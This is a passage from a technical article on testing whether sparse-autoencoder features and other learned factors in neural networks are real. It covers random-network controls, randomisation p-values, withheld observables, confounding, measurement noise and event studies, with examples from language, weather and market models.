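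No run recovered the full dictionary or merged a pair. Only 0.42% of the planted features had their own match with a cosine of at least 0.95, yet reconstruction was almost perfect. This is less surprising given that the SAEs used roughly 75 to 120 active features per input, counting even tiny activation values, while the data had about four to eight. With more active features than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct an input without having found any of the true directions.

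The SAEs still matched the planted features better than chance. The median planted feature had a best cosine of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for a random dictionary of 256 directions. In the best setting for 256-feature dictionaries, doubling the number of updates raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs with the usual optimiser, which updates on small batches, also produced no full recovery and no merges.

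In every setting, all 20 seeds ended in this state, with final losses that agreed to three decimal places. An analyst who didn't know the planted features might have taken this agreement, along with the excellent reconstruction, as a sign of success. Plascencia doesn't report whether individual directions matched between seeds, so the runs may have reached the same kind of wrong solution through different features. If so, comparing the features one-to-one would have exposed the problem.

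A one-to-one match between two runs is necessary, but not sufficient, for both to have recovered a true feature closely. If both runs recover a true feature with a cosine of 0.95, each direction is about 18 degrees from the truth. The two directions are then at most about 36 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.80, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.7. A feature with no match in another run therefore can't be a true feature that both runs recovered this closely. But two runs can agree perfectly on a direction whose cosine with the nearest true feature is only 0.6. When Gerasimov and colleagues retrained SAEs on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable type, but Plascencia's results are a reason not to treat that stability as evidence of recovery.

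### Freezing parts of the SAE

Nobody can plant features in an ordinary language model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to random controls for real activations. They trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then trained three restricted versions with the same data and settings:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random vectors that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the constant terms.
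- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has gone too far.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what each feature responds to are random and fixed. Training can change only the activation threshold and the decoder.

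They compared these SAEs on three measures used to argue that SAE features are meaningful. For interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a feature from the passages that activated it most. A second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.50. For sparse probing, they picked the feature that best separated texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. For causal editing, they tested whether swapping feature values could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

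Their summary compares the restricted SAEs with full training at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These scores do not all come from the same restricted SAE, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
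| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse at causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and did worse at probing. The soft-frozen decoder also came close to full training on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90), whereas only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

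"Match" is therefore too strong a word for the overall result. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across layers, models and SAE types. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for single-feature probing and 20 for causal editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

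The results still cast doubt on the measures. Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing, so an SAE with random decoder directions achieved most of a fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score of 0.72 on its own is therefore little evidence that the SAE learned the right directions.

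Causal editing has a different problem, which is that half of the score measures whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing can probably score close to 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE scored 0.485 on causal editing, even though it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527 on causal editing. Since both scores are close to 0.5, we can't conclude much about either SAE from how similar they are.

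Controls can include a model known to be perfect as well as models known to be bad. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in SAEBench, a widely used suite, on data with planted features. The controls included SAEs with random weights, an SAE whose decoder directions were shuffled among its features, and a perfect "oracle" built from the planted features. A measure that can't rank the oracle above the damaged SAEs is no use for choosing between real ones. Chanin found that two of the measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several reliability checks, and recommends that researchers stop using them.

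### Does a soft-frozen decoder still learn?

One objection to the soft-frozen control is that it isn't random, because its encoder trains freely and the cosine limit of 0.8 allows each decoder direction to turn by up to 37 degrees.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that the chance of a given true feature lying within 37 degrees of a random starting direction is at most exp(−nτ²/2), where n is the number of dimensions and τ is the minimum cosine. With n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, this is about 10⁻³²⁰, so even with 73,728 starting directions, the SAE has practically no chance of representing an arbitrary feature exactly.

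The calculation rules out exact alignment, but partial alignment is easy. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can turn 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine of 0.6. The closest of the 73,728 starting directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and after the same turn could reach 0.67, just under the 0.7 cut-off for a match.

The scores at different limits, again for BatchTopK, suggest that this partial learning matters. The second column gives the highest cosine a direction can reach with a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

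| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with the feature | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

(The frozen decoder here starts from evenly spread directions, like the soft-frozen ones. The earlier table used directions drawn to resemble real activations, which gave better reconstruction and probing.)

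Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that editing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. The comparison with the fully frozen decoder is more informative, because letting the directions move by up to 18 degrees raised the causal editing score from 0.562 to 0.681. Good editing scores seem to need a little learning in the decoder, but probing scores don't show the same pattern.

Korznikov and colleagues chose this control because of how their SAEs trained. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. They suspect that much of what looks like feature discovery consists of small adjustments to random directions. How far the directions move may depend on the training settings. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained SAEs on the same language model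 for only 12 million tokens, and the unrestricted decoder directions ended with a median cosine of 0.23 to their starting points.

Noël also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when one feature was switched off, relative to the size of the change in its activations. The effect was 2.10 times as large for a trained SAE as for an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as large as for a soft-frozen one. Noël attributes most of the advantage to the trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder may also contribute, because the gap between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs depended on how tightly that decoder was constrained. In a matched comparison, the trained SAE's effect was 1.11 times as large with a limit of 0.80, which is not clearly an advantage, and 1.36 times as large with a limit of 0.90.

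A soft-frozen control can show that a good score doesn't require accurate decoder directions. An analyst has to leave both the encoder and the decoder random to measure the score of an SAE that has learned nothing.

### Networks with random weights

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE and kept the language model intact, whereas Heap and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on language models whose weights were wholly or mostly random. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third was randomised in the same way but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token.

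The study also included a control on which the interpretability score should fail. The trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. A language model then tried to judge from each feature's description whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. Scores for the noise control were near chance, while the randomised models scored close to the trained one, especially at the largest size. The score evidently falls when the activations have no consistent link to the text, but it hardly changes when the network loses everything it learned.

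Simple algebra shows how a random network can preserve sparse structure in its inputs, the possible cause mentioned in the first section. Suppose that x = Dz plus noise, with z sparse. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Because the code z is unchanged and only the dictionary is different, an SAE trained on the output could find features that respond to the same words as before. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

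Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, so a typical feature responded to one word or a few. Descriptions of such simple features, such as "responds to the word *Tuesday*", can easily score well, which helps explain why the trained and random networks had such similar scores.

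The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interpretability scores did separate a trained one-layer network from a random one. SAEs have also extracted far more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way words are, so a random network has less sparsity in its input to pass on. Seed stability seems to be a better test for telling trained networks from random ones, since the share of stable features collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2.

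### A p-value from randomised networks

Comparing one trained network with one random network doesn't show how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests.

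The analyst first computes a statistic T on the trained network, such as a classifier's accuracy. The next step is to randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis on each version, and count the versions whose statistic is at least as high as T. Then

p = (1 + number of exceedances) / (B + 1)

For example, an analyst trains an SAE on the imaginary share-price forecaster and looks for the feature that correlates most strongly with an index of financial strain. The highest correlation is 0.62. The analyst then makes 99 forecasters with random weights, trains an SAE on each, and again takes the highest correlation. Seven of them reach 0.62 or more, so

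p = (1 + 7) / (99 + 1) = 0.08

The usual formula for a correlation over thousands of trading days would have given a tiny p-value, but it doesn't account for the search through thousands of features. The randomisation test does, because it repeats that search for each random forecaster. The test would have been worthless if the analyst had compared the real forecaster's best feature with an arbitrary feature of each random one.

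The ones are added because the real network is counted among the draws. If training made no difference to the statistic, the real forecaster would be one of 100 interchangeable forecasters and its correlation would be equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top eight would be 8/100. Without the added ones, a result with no exceedances would have a p-value of zero, which 99 draws can't justify.

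With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.5 for one network and about 0.048 for 20. Testing more hypotheses requires more networks. To test 12 layers at an overall level of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, the analyst needs at least 239. Testing each of 16,384 features this way would take more than 300,000, which is another reason to compare only the best feature of each run.

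The paper's examples use linear probes on the layers of BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

### Choosing what to randomise

The part-of-speech result does not mean that BERT's other layers lack information about nouns and verbs. Much of that information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The test asks whether training added anything to it. A different randomisation would have asked a different question:

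| What the analyst randomises | What stays the same | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Network and text | Do the activations carry the property at all? |
| All the network's weights | Architecture and text | Did training add to what a random network passes on? |
| Every layer after the embeddings | Trained embeddings and text | Did the later layers add to what the embeddings hold? |
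| One block of layers | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The SAE's encoder or decoder | Trained network and text | Does the score depend on what that part of the SAE learned? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the third of these questions with place names. A linear model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, far better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained network's final layers beat the random layers by about 25 standard deviations of the random results. The comparison with random layers is needed to claim that the trained layers build a map, since the embeddings' score alone could only support a claim that the network contains geographic information.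 The p-value alone wouldn't show the size of the difference, because with 100 random draws it can't fall below 0.0099.

Some random controls don't test the analyst's claim. Rotating all the activations at random preserves the distances between them, so a standard linear classifier does just as well afterwards. This control is useless for testing such a classifier, but it suits a claim about a single neuron, which depends on the original axes. Other controls are too easy to beat. Shuffling the index of financial strain day by day removes its slow rises and falls, so almost any slowly changing feature will correlate better with the real index than with the shuffled versions. Placebo dates address a similar problem in studies of events.

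Computing time also affects the choice. Shuffling labels reuses activations the analyst has already stored, whereas randomising the network means training a new SAE each time. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the 20 random networks needed for a p-value below 0.05 would take about ten days.

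## Regression against observables the model never saw

To show that a factor tracks something outside the model, which random controls can't do, an analyst needs a separate measurement of whatever the factor's name refers to. If the imaginary share-price forecaster really has a "market stress" feature, the feature's values should rise and fall with a measure of stress that the forecaster never received, such as the premium that banks charge one another for unsecured loans.

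### What counts as withheld

An observable is withheld if the model did not receive it as an input or training target and nobody used it to select the factor or tune the analysis (for example, to choose the sparsity penalty). It must also not be a near-copy of an input. Stock-market volatility may be absent from the forecaster's data, but anyone can compute it from share prices, so a high correlation between the factor and volatility would show little more than that the forecaster received share prices.

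Published comparisons often use observables the model has already seen. Luo, Paige and Griffin (2025), in *Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder*, compressed a large set of US economic series into a few factors and interpreted the factors by their correlations with those same series. Each factor correlated more strongly with its "anchor group", a set of series that the model reconstructs from that factor alone, than with other series. The model's design makes this result close to inevitable, so the correlations help describe the factors but don't test whether they are real.

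In other cases it is harder to judge whether the model saw the observable. AlphaEarth, a Google model, summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. It computes these numbers from satellite and radar images alone, but it was also trained to reproduce elevation data and label maps. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares SAE features of AlphaEarth with 14 published maps of land cover and similar properties. Those maps were not inputs, but AlphaEarth may have learned from maps much like them.

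### Training, discovery and confirmation

The analyst divides the data into three parts. The model trains on the first. The analyst can search freely in the second to pick the factor, choose a time lag and fit the regression. The analyst then fixes everything and computes the score once on the third. For the forecaster, these parts might be 2000–2010, 2011–2016 and 2017–2022.

The regression predicts the observable y from the factors:

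ŷ = a + b₁f₁ + … + bₖfₖ

The out-of-sample score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where the sums run over the confirmation data and ȳ is the mean of y in the discovery data. A score of zero means that the factors predict no better than this constant, and a negative score means that they predict worse.

The score needs a baseline built from the raw inputs. If a regression on recent returns, volatility and trading volume reaches an R² of 0.40, and adding the "market stress" feature raises it to 0.46, the feature contributes 0.06 beyond those inputs, even if it would have scored 0.42 on its own. The network computes the feature from its inputs, so the feature can't contain information they lack, and a flexible enough baseline would always reach the same R² without it. A gain shows that the feature captures something the baseline missed, and a gain over a stronger baseline is more impressive.

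A factor can also perform worse than simpler quantities. For each type of land, Benson and colleagues picked the most specific SAE feature and the most specific of AlphaEarth's 64 original numbers. They scored both by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The original numbers averaged 0.84 and the SAE features 0.75.

The SAE features did respond to fewer types of land. In one SAE, 88% of features matched at most one of 20 groups of land types, but most of these matched none. The figure was 89% for an SAE with a frozen random decoder. This narrowness follows from sparsity, because a feature had to be active on at least 30% of a group's area to count as a match, and the average feature was active on only 1.6% of all land.

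### Many tests

An analyst who compares 1,024 factors with 20 observables runs 20,480 tests. If no factor is related to any observable, about 1,024 of those tests will still pass at the 5% level. If the tests are also independent, about 64% of the factors will appear to track at least one observable.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/20,480, or about 0.0000024. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among the accepted ones. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k results. With q = 0.05, accepting 100 of the 20,480 results would require the hundredth smallest p-value to be at most 0.00024. On average, no more than about five of those 100 would be false.

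A separate confirmation set reduces the number of tests. If the analyst uses the discovery data to choose one factor for each observable, only 20 tests remain for the confirmation set, and one false hit is expected at the 5% level.

The usual formulas for p-values assume independent observations, but neighbouring places have similar weather, so the p-values can be wrong. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, faced this problem with sparse autoencoder features from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting network. They labelled each feature by the weather variable most strongly associated with it. To see how strong an association could arise by chance, they rotated each feature's pattern of activity around the globe by 127 different amounts and measured the association each time. A rotated pattern keeps its size, shape and latitude but no longer lines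 up with the weather.

Gu and Last then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.05. They also required the strongest association to be clearly stronger than the second strongest, a check of discriminant validity. On artificial data with no real alignment, the whole procedure labelled 2.7% of features. But the weather variables were not withheld from the model, because they came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplies GraphCast's inputs. Gu and Last describe the labels only as statistical associations.

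### Confounding

Suppose the "market stress" feature f correlates at 0.6 with the bank-loan premium y. The feature also correlates at 0.8 with recent volatility x, one of the forecaster's inputs, and the premium correlates at 0.75 with the same volatility. The partial correlation measures what remains between f and y after removing what a straight-line fit on x explains in each:

r(f, y | x) = [r(f, y) − r(f, x) r(y, x)] / √[(1 − r(f, x)²)(1 − r(y, x)²)]

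The numerator is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Volatility accounts for the whole correlation between the feature and the premium, so, at least in a linear regression, the feature doesn't help predict the premium once volatility is included. The feature may still be a good measure of volatility, in which case only its name is wrong.

The correction is incomplete if the control variable is noisy. Suppose noise makes up 20% of the variance in the analyst's record of volatility. The record's correlations with the feature and the premium shrink to 0.716 and 0.671, and the partial correlation is 0.23 instead of zero. With a few thousand independent observations, 0.23 would look highly significant.

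Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, found an extreme case of confounding in networks trained to solve differential equations. One network failed to learn a wave travelling at speed 30, yet one of its SAE features correlated at 0.96 with x − 30t, the coordinate that moves with the wave. Position x ran only from −1 to 1 while 30t ran from 0 to 30, so this coordinate mostly measures time. The partial correlation controlling for time was −0.04.

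An analyst can only remove nuisance variables that someone has measured. An analyst can also compare cases with similar values of the nuisance variable, as a neutrino study discussed later does.

### Noise

Noise has the opposite effect and hides real relationships. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that would return if someone repeated it. Suppose the true correlation between the feature and the premium is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. The analyst will then observe about

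0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.59

Even a perfect relationship would produce a measured correlation of only 0.73, or an R² of 0.54, so a modest score may be due more to noisy measurement than to a wrong name for the factor.

Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It assumes that the errors average to zero and are independent between the two measurements. It also needs good estimates of reliability. If the observed correlation is 0.2 and the analyst estimates the reliabilities at 0.02 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 1.49, which is impossible.

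This happened with real data when Li and Ni applied the correction to two scores of how difficult images are for a network to learn, using about 500 images in each of 100 classes. The result exceeded one in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the mean squared error is infinite even if the correlation is computed on one set of training runs and the reliabilities on another. The squared correction contains one divided by the estimated reliability, and if estimates just above zero are possible, the average of that quantity diverges as the integral of 1/t does near zero.

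Their rule is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by upper confidence limits instead of the estimates. In the example above, upper limits of 0.65 and 0.92 would turn 0.59 into 0.76, slightly less than the true 0.8. If either reliability fails the test, the analyst reports the original correlation and states that it is uncorrected. In simulations with 50 cases and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule resulted in no correction 87% of the time. With 500 cases, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

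Errors from the same training run are often related. In Li and Ni's data, the errors in the two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from one run. They therefore used scores from different runs, and the rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. A withheld observable usually has its own sources of error, so independence is more plausible. However, a trading halt could disturb both share prices and a measure of financial strain.

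Whether the correction should include a factor's reliability depends on the claim. For a claim about one published SAE, only noise in the observable matters, because the SAE's activation values are the same each time anyone computes them. A claim about the factor that this kind of training tends to produce requires retraining with different seeds, and reliability is then the agreement between the activation values of matched factors. For the best-aligned features in Patil and colleagues' networks, this agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.81, even though the decoder directions matched hardly better than random ones.

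### Trends, seasons and neighbours

Two unrelated series that change slowly can correlate strongly by chance. Suppose each day's value is φ times the previous day's value plus fresh noise, with φ₁ for one series and φ₂ for the other. For estimating their correlation, n days are then worth only about

n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

independent observations. If both φs are 0.99, ten years of trading, or 2,500 days, are worth about 25. Chance correlations will typically be around 0.2 instead of 0.02, and an ordinary test at the 5% level will find a "significant" relationship about 84% of the time. When φ reaches one, the series wander without returning to any average, and large chance correlations persist however long the record is. Economists call this spurious regression.

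Autocorrelation can still inflate the fit when the analyst holds out random days, because nearly every held-out day has a neighbour in the fitting data. Blocked validation holds out whole periods, such as a year, and leaves a gap on either side so that the last days of one block can't help predict the first days of the next. A steady trend can still carry over from one block to another. If share prices and bank lending both rise for 20 years, each will predict the other in any held-out year. The analyst should also test whether changes in the factor track changes in the observable.

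Two otherwise unrelated series can also correlate because they share a seasonal cycle. If an annual cycle accounts for 90% of the variance of each, and they peak together, they will correlate at 0.9. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found two GraphCast features that appear to follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. Sea ice is a promising withheld observable because GraphCast has no variable for it, but a shared seasonal cycle could explain the match. When they trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights, its features had daily and yearly cycles too. A more demanding test would subtract the average for each time of year and check whether the feature is unusual in years when the ice is unusual. MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only correlation.

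Comparisons with maps have the same problem, because almost any feature confined to one part of the world will match a climate zone to some extent. Benson and colleagues found three features that seemed to divide woodland into tropical, dry and northern types. For one of them, 80% of the 2,000 places with the highest values had a tropical rainforest climate. But random compact groups of forest sites of the same size agreed with climate and vegetation maps about as well.

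### Storm records and GraphCast

For their main tests, MacMillan and Ouellette used records of extreme weather, which are better observables than a seasonal cycle. People had marked three kinds of event on weather maps: tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) and blocking (high-pressure areas that stay in place and divert other weather). GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points with 512 activations each. For every SAE feature, MacMillan and Ouellette fitted a logistic regression that used only that feature to predict whether a point lay inside a marked event in 2019–2021.

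The best feature of an SAE with 4,096 features reached an F1 of 0.48 on cyclones, while the best single neuron reached 0.01. Cyclones covered only about one point in 10,000, so 0.48 is far above chance. The SAE therefore isolates cyclones much better than individual neurons do, but this comparison lacks a baseline built from the inputs. GraphCast receives winds and pressure, so a simple rule based on rotating air might also find many cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that such a feature merely detects strong rotation at certain latitudes.

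For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron reached 0.30 and beat one of the SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers are closely related to the amount of water vapour in the air. GraphCast receives humidity as an input, so this observable is close to a copy of something the model was given.

No SAE had a good feature for blocking, and the best F1 was 0.1. GraphCast might still represent blocking across several features, which a test of single features would miss. Blocking also involves persistence over days, but GraphCast receives the weather at only two moments six hours apart.

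The GraphCast with random weights is a weaker control here because MacMillan and Ouellette compared maps of the most active features by eye. They found that features from the random network mainly marked particular regions of the globe. They did not run the cyclone regression on that network, which would have given a number to compare with 0.48.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, repeated the cyclone test using a different record, an international archive of storm tracks. They trained SAEs on data from 1979–2017 and compared the SAEs' features with 205 cyclones from 2018–2019. At each time step, they measured the overlap between the area where a feature was active and the area of strong winds. In their main SAE, the best feature had a median F1 of 0.512 and the next best had 0.203. They selected the best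 feature on the same two years they used to score it, but this probably inflated its score only slightly because its lead was so large.

The result depended more on the seed. Across five SAEs for the same layer, the best feature's score ranged between 0.345 and 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged between 0.027 and 0.308. GraphCast's activations evidently contain information about cyclone position, but not every SAE captures it in a single feature.

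Liu and colleagues also compared each feature's activity with the pressure pattern around the storm and found a median rank correlation of 0.644 for the main feature. The pressure data and GraphCast's inputs both come from ERA5, so this correlation describes the feature but does not test it against withheld data. Comparing features with the storm's position six hours later is more informative, because GraphCast has not yet received that position. In roughly the second half of the network's 16 layers, the best features matched the later position better than the current one. Storms move little in six hours, so the two positions are similar, but a feature that only copied the current weather should match the current position better.

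A match with a few famous events is weaker evidence than a match with a complete record. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) trained an SAE with 975 usable features on another weather model. One feature peaked on 27 June 2019, during a European heatwave, and another on 14 September 2018, when Typhoon Mangkhut was at its height. Every feature peaks on some day, so among 975 features, a few are likely to peak during a well-known event by chance. Scoring the features against all heatwaves and typhoons would also have counted missed events and false alarms.

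### Market data

Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Financial World Modeling*, ran a much larger comparison on US share prices. They trained the same kind of network in 18 ways and tested each version in 32 months between 2008 and 2025, using only the preceding six months for training. They then used a penalised linear regression on the network's factors to predict the return over the next 15 minutes, the change in volatility, and the change in the spread (the gap between buying and selling prices). They scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the actual values.

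| Network | Return | Volatility change | Spread change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0170 | 0.0694 | 0.1692 |
| Best self-supervised result | 0.0205 | 0.0721 | 0.1691 |
| Weakest self-supervised result | 0.0095 | 0.0256 | 0.0302 |
| Trained on all three targets | 0.0311 | 0.0941 | 0.2455 |

Fourteen of the 18 versions were self-supervised, meaning they learned from the structure of the market data without being given the three targets. Of these, eight beat the untrained network on returns, five on volatility and none on the spread. Without this comparison, a correlation of 0.169 for the spread might have looked like evidence that training had taught the network about trading costs. The version trained on all three targets did best overall, but those targets were not withheld from it.

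The choice of month accounted for 97.2% to 99.9% of the variation in scores across months and seeds. Retraining ten times and testing in a single month would therefore give a precise but unrepresentative answer. To compare versions, Merchant and colleagues subtracted the untrained network's score in each month, which removed most of this variation.

They also examined how the factors were organised, for example whether observations from the same day or the same firm lay close together. In another test, they estimated the common movements behind share returns and tried to predict each firm's sensitivity to these movements from its factors, scoring only on firms left out of the fit. The networks' ranking on these tests was almost unrelated to their ranking on forecasting (ρ = −0.19). With only 19 networks, including the untrained one, the margin of error is wide, roughly −0.6 to 0.3. Even so,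 the result does not support using forecasting skill as evidence that a network has organised the market in a meaningful way, so the two properties need separate tests.

### A preregistered test

Patil and colleagues tested whether the last hidden layer of a network trained to solve a differential equation represents the equation's terms separately. In Burgers' equation, for example, one term describes how a wave carries itself along (advection) and another describes how it spreads out (diffusion). They fixed their predictions in advance. Their networks take a position x and a time t and return the solution u, and training penalises any mismatch between the two sides of the equation.

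They computed the terms from exact or independent numerical solutions. If they had used the network's output instead, its last hidden layer would be bound to match the terms even if the solution were wrong, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. But where the network is accurate, its output is nearly the same as the independent solution, so using a separate source doesn't by itself rule out that the layer is matching a near-copy of the output.

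They therefore used two comparisons. One was with 23 other networks, of which five were untrained and 18 had learned different equations. Shuffling the points would have been too easy a control, because every smooth quantity passed it. The other comparison was a regression on x, t, the output u and their products up to the third power, which they added afterwards as an exploratory check. These are the R² values:

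| Equation and term | Trained network | 95th percentile of other networks | Regression on x, t and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers, advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers, diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion, advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion, diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

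Before training on these three problems, Patil and colleagues stored a time-stamped record of five predictions and the rules for scoring them. All five held, with 23 of 24 individual items passing. One was a negative control, which predicted that a network trained on the problem would not beat the other networks by the required margin at representing the size of the solution, since any network can represent it. Some of their advance predictions for other equations failed. For example, a network trained on the KdV equation for water waves did no better than the other networks at representing the slope of the wave (0.994 against 0.997).

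The diffusion terms are the strongest evidence, because the regression on x, t and u recovers them only partly. The advection terms are less convincing, especially in the last equation, where the same regression reaches 0.96. But the regression had only 20 terms, while the hidden layer had 128 units, so a more flexible baseline might narrow the gap.

Two features of the design limit how far the result extends. Patil and colleagues held out random points on a fine grid, so nearly every test point had close neighbours in the fitting data. The comparison with the other networks is still fair because they had the same advantage, but an R² of 0.99 doesn't show that the regression would work in a region the fitting data didn't cover. The new problems were also fairly similar to the old ones, since two of the three are variants of Burgers' equation, which the researchers had used to develop their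 method.

The high scores are also for the whole layer, not for any named factor. The best single SAE feature for the Burgers diffusion term correlated with it at 0.682 in the trained network, against 0.520 in the other networks. That is an R² of about 0.47, less than half of what the full layer achieves. The trained network does represent diffusion, but an analyst who labelled that feature "diffusion" would be naming only part of the representation.

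## Event windows and altered inputs

A factor can correlate with a withheld observable for years and still fail to respond when the thing it is named after changes. Researchers can test for a response by comparing the factor before and after a real change, or by editing the input and running the model again.

### The event-window procedure

Economists have long used event studies to measure how share prices react to news. The same procedure works for a learned factor:

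1. Before looking at the factor, fix the list of events, the length of the window and the direction in which the factor should move.
2. Estimate the factor's normal behaviour from an earlier period that ends some days before the event, in case the news leaked.
3. Subtract the expected value from the actual value inside the window. The difference is the abnormal movement.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on placebo dates, when no event took place.

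The expected value can be the factor's average before the event. Financial event studies usually fit a regression, R = α + βF + error, where R is a share's return and F is the return of the whole market. The abnormal return is R − (α̂ + β̂F), where α̂ and β̂ are estimated from the period before the event. For a learned factor, F can be a nuisance variable such as trading volume.

Suppose the analyst with the share-price forecaster takes 12 bank failures from an official list and predicts that the "market stress" factor will rise. The window is the day of the failure and the next two trading days. The normal period is the 120 trading days that end ten days before the failure. The jump at event i is

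Jᵢ = (average of f in the window − average of f in the normal period) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the factor's three-day averages in the normal period. The 12 jumps average 1.4.

If the jumps were independent and had a standard deviation of one, the standard error of their average would be 1/√12 ≈ 0.29, and 1.4 would be nearly five standard errors above zero. But a factor that drifts will often be far from its earlier average on dates when nothing happened. The analyst therefore draws 999 sets of 12 placebo dates and finds that 30 sets have an average jump of at least 1.4. The randomisation formula used earlier for random networks gives

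p = (1 + 30) / (999 + 1) = 0.031

This is much weaker evidence than you would expect from five standard errors. If the analyst had not predicted a rise, falls of 1.4 or more would count too, and the p-value might roughly double.

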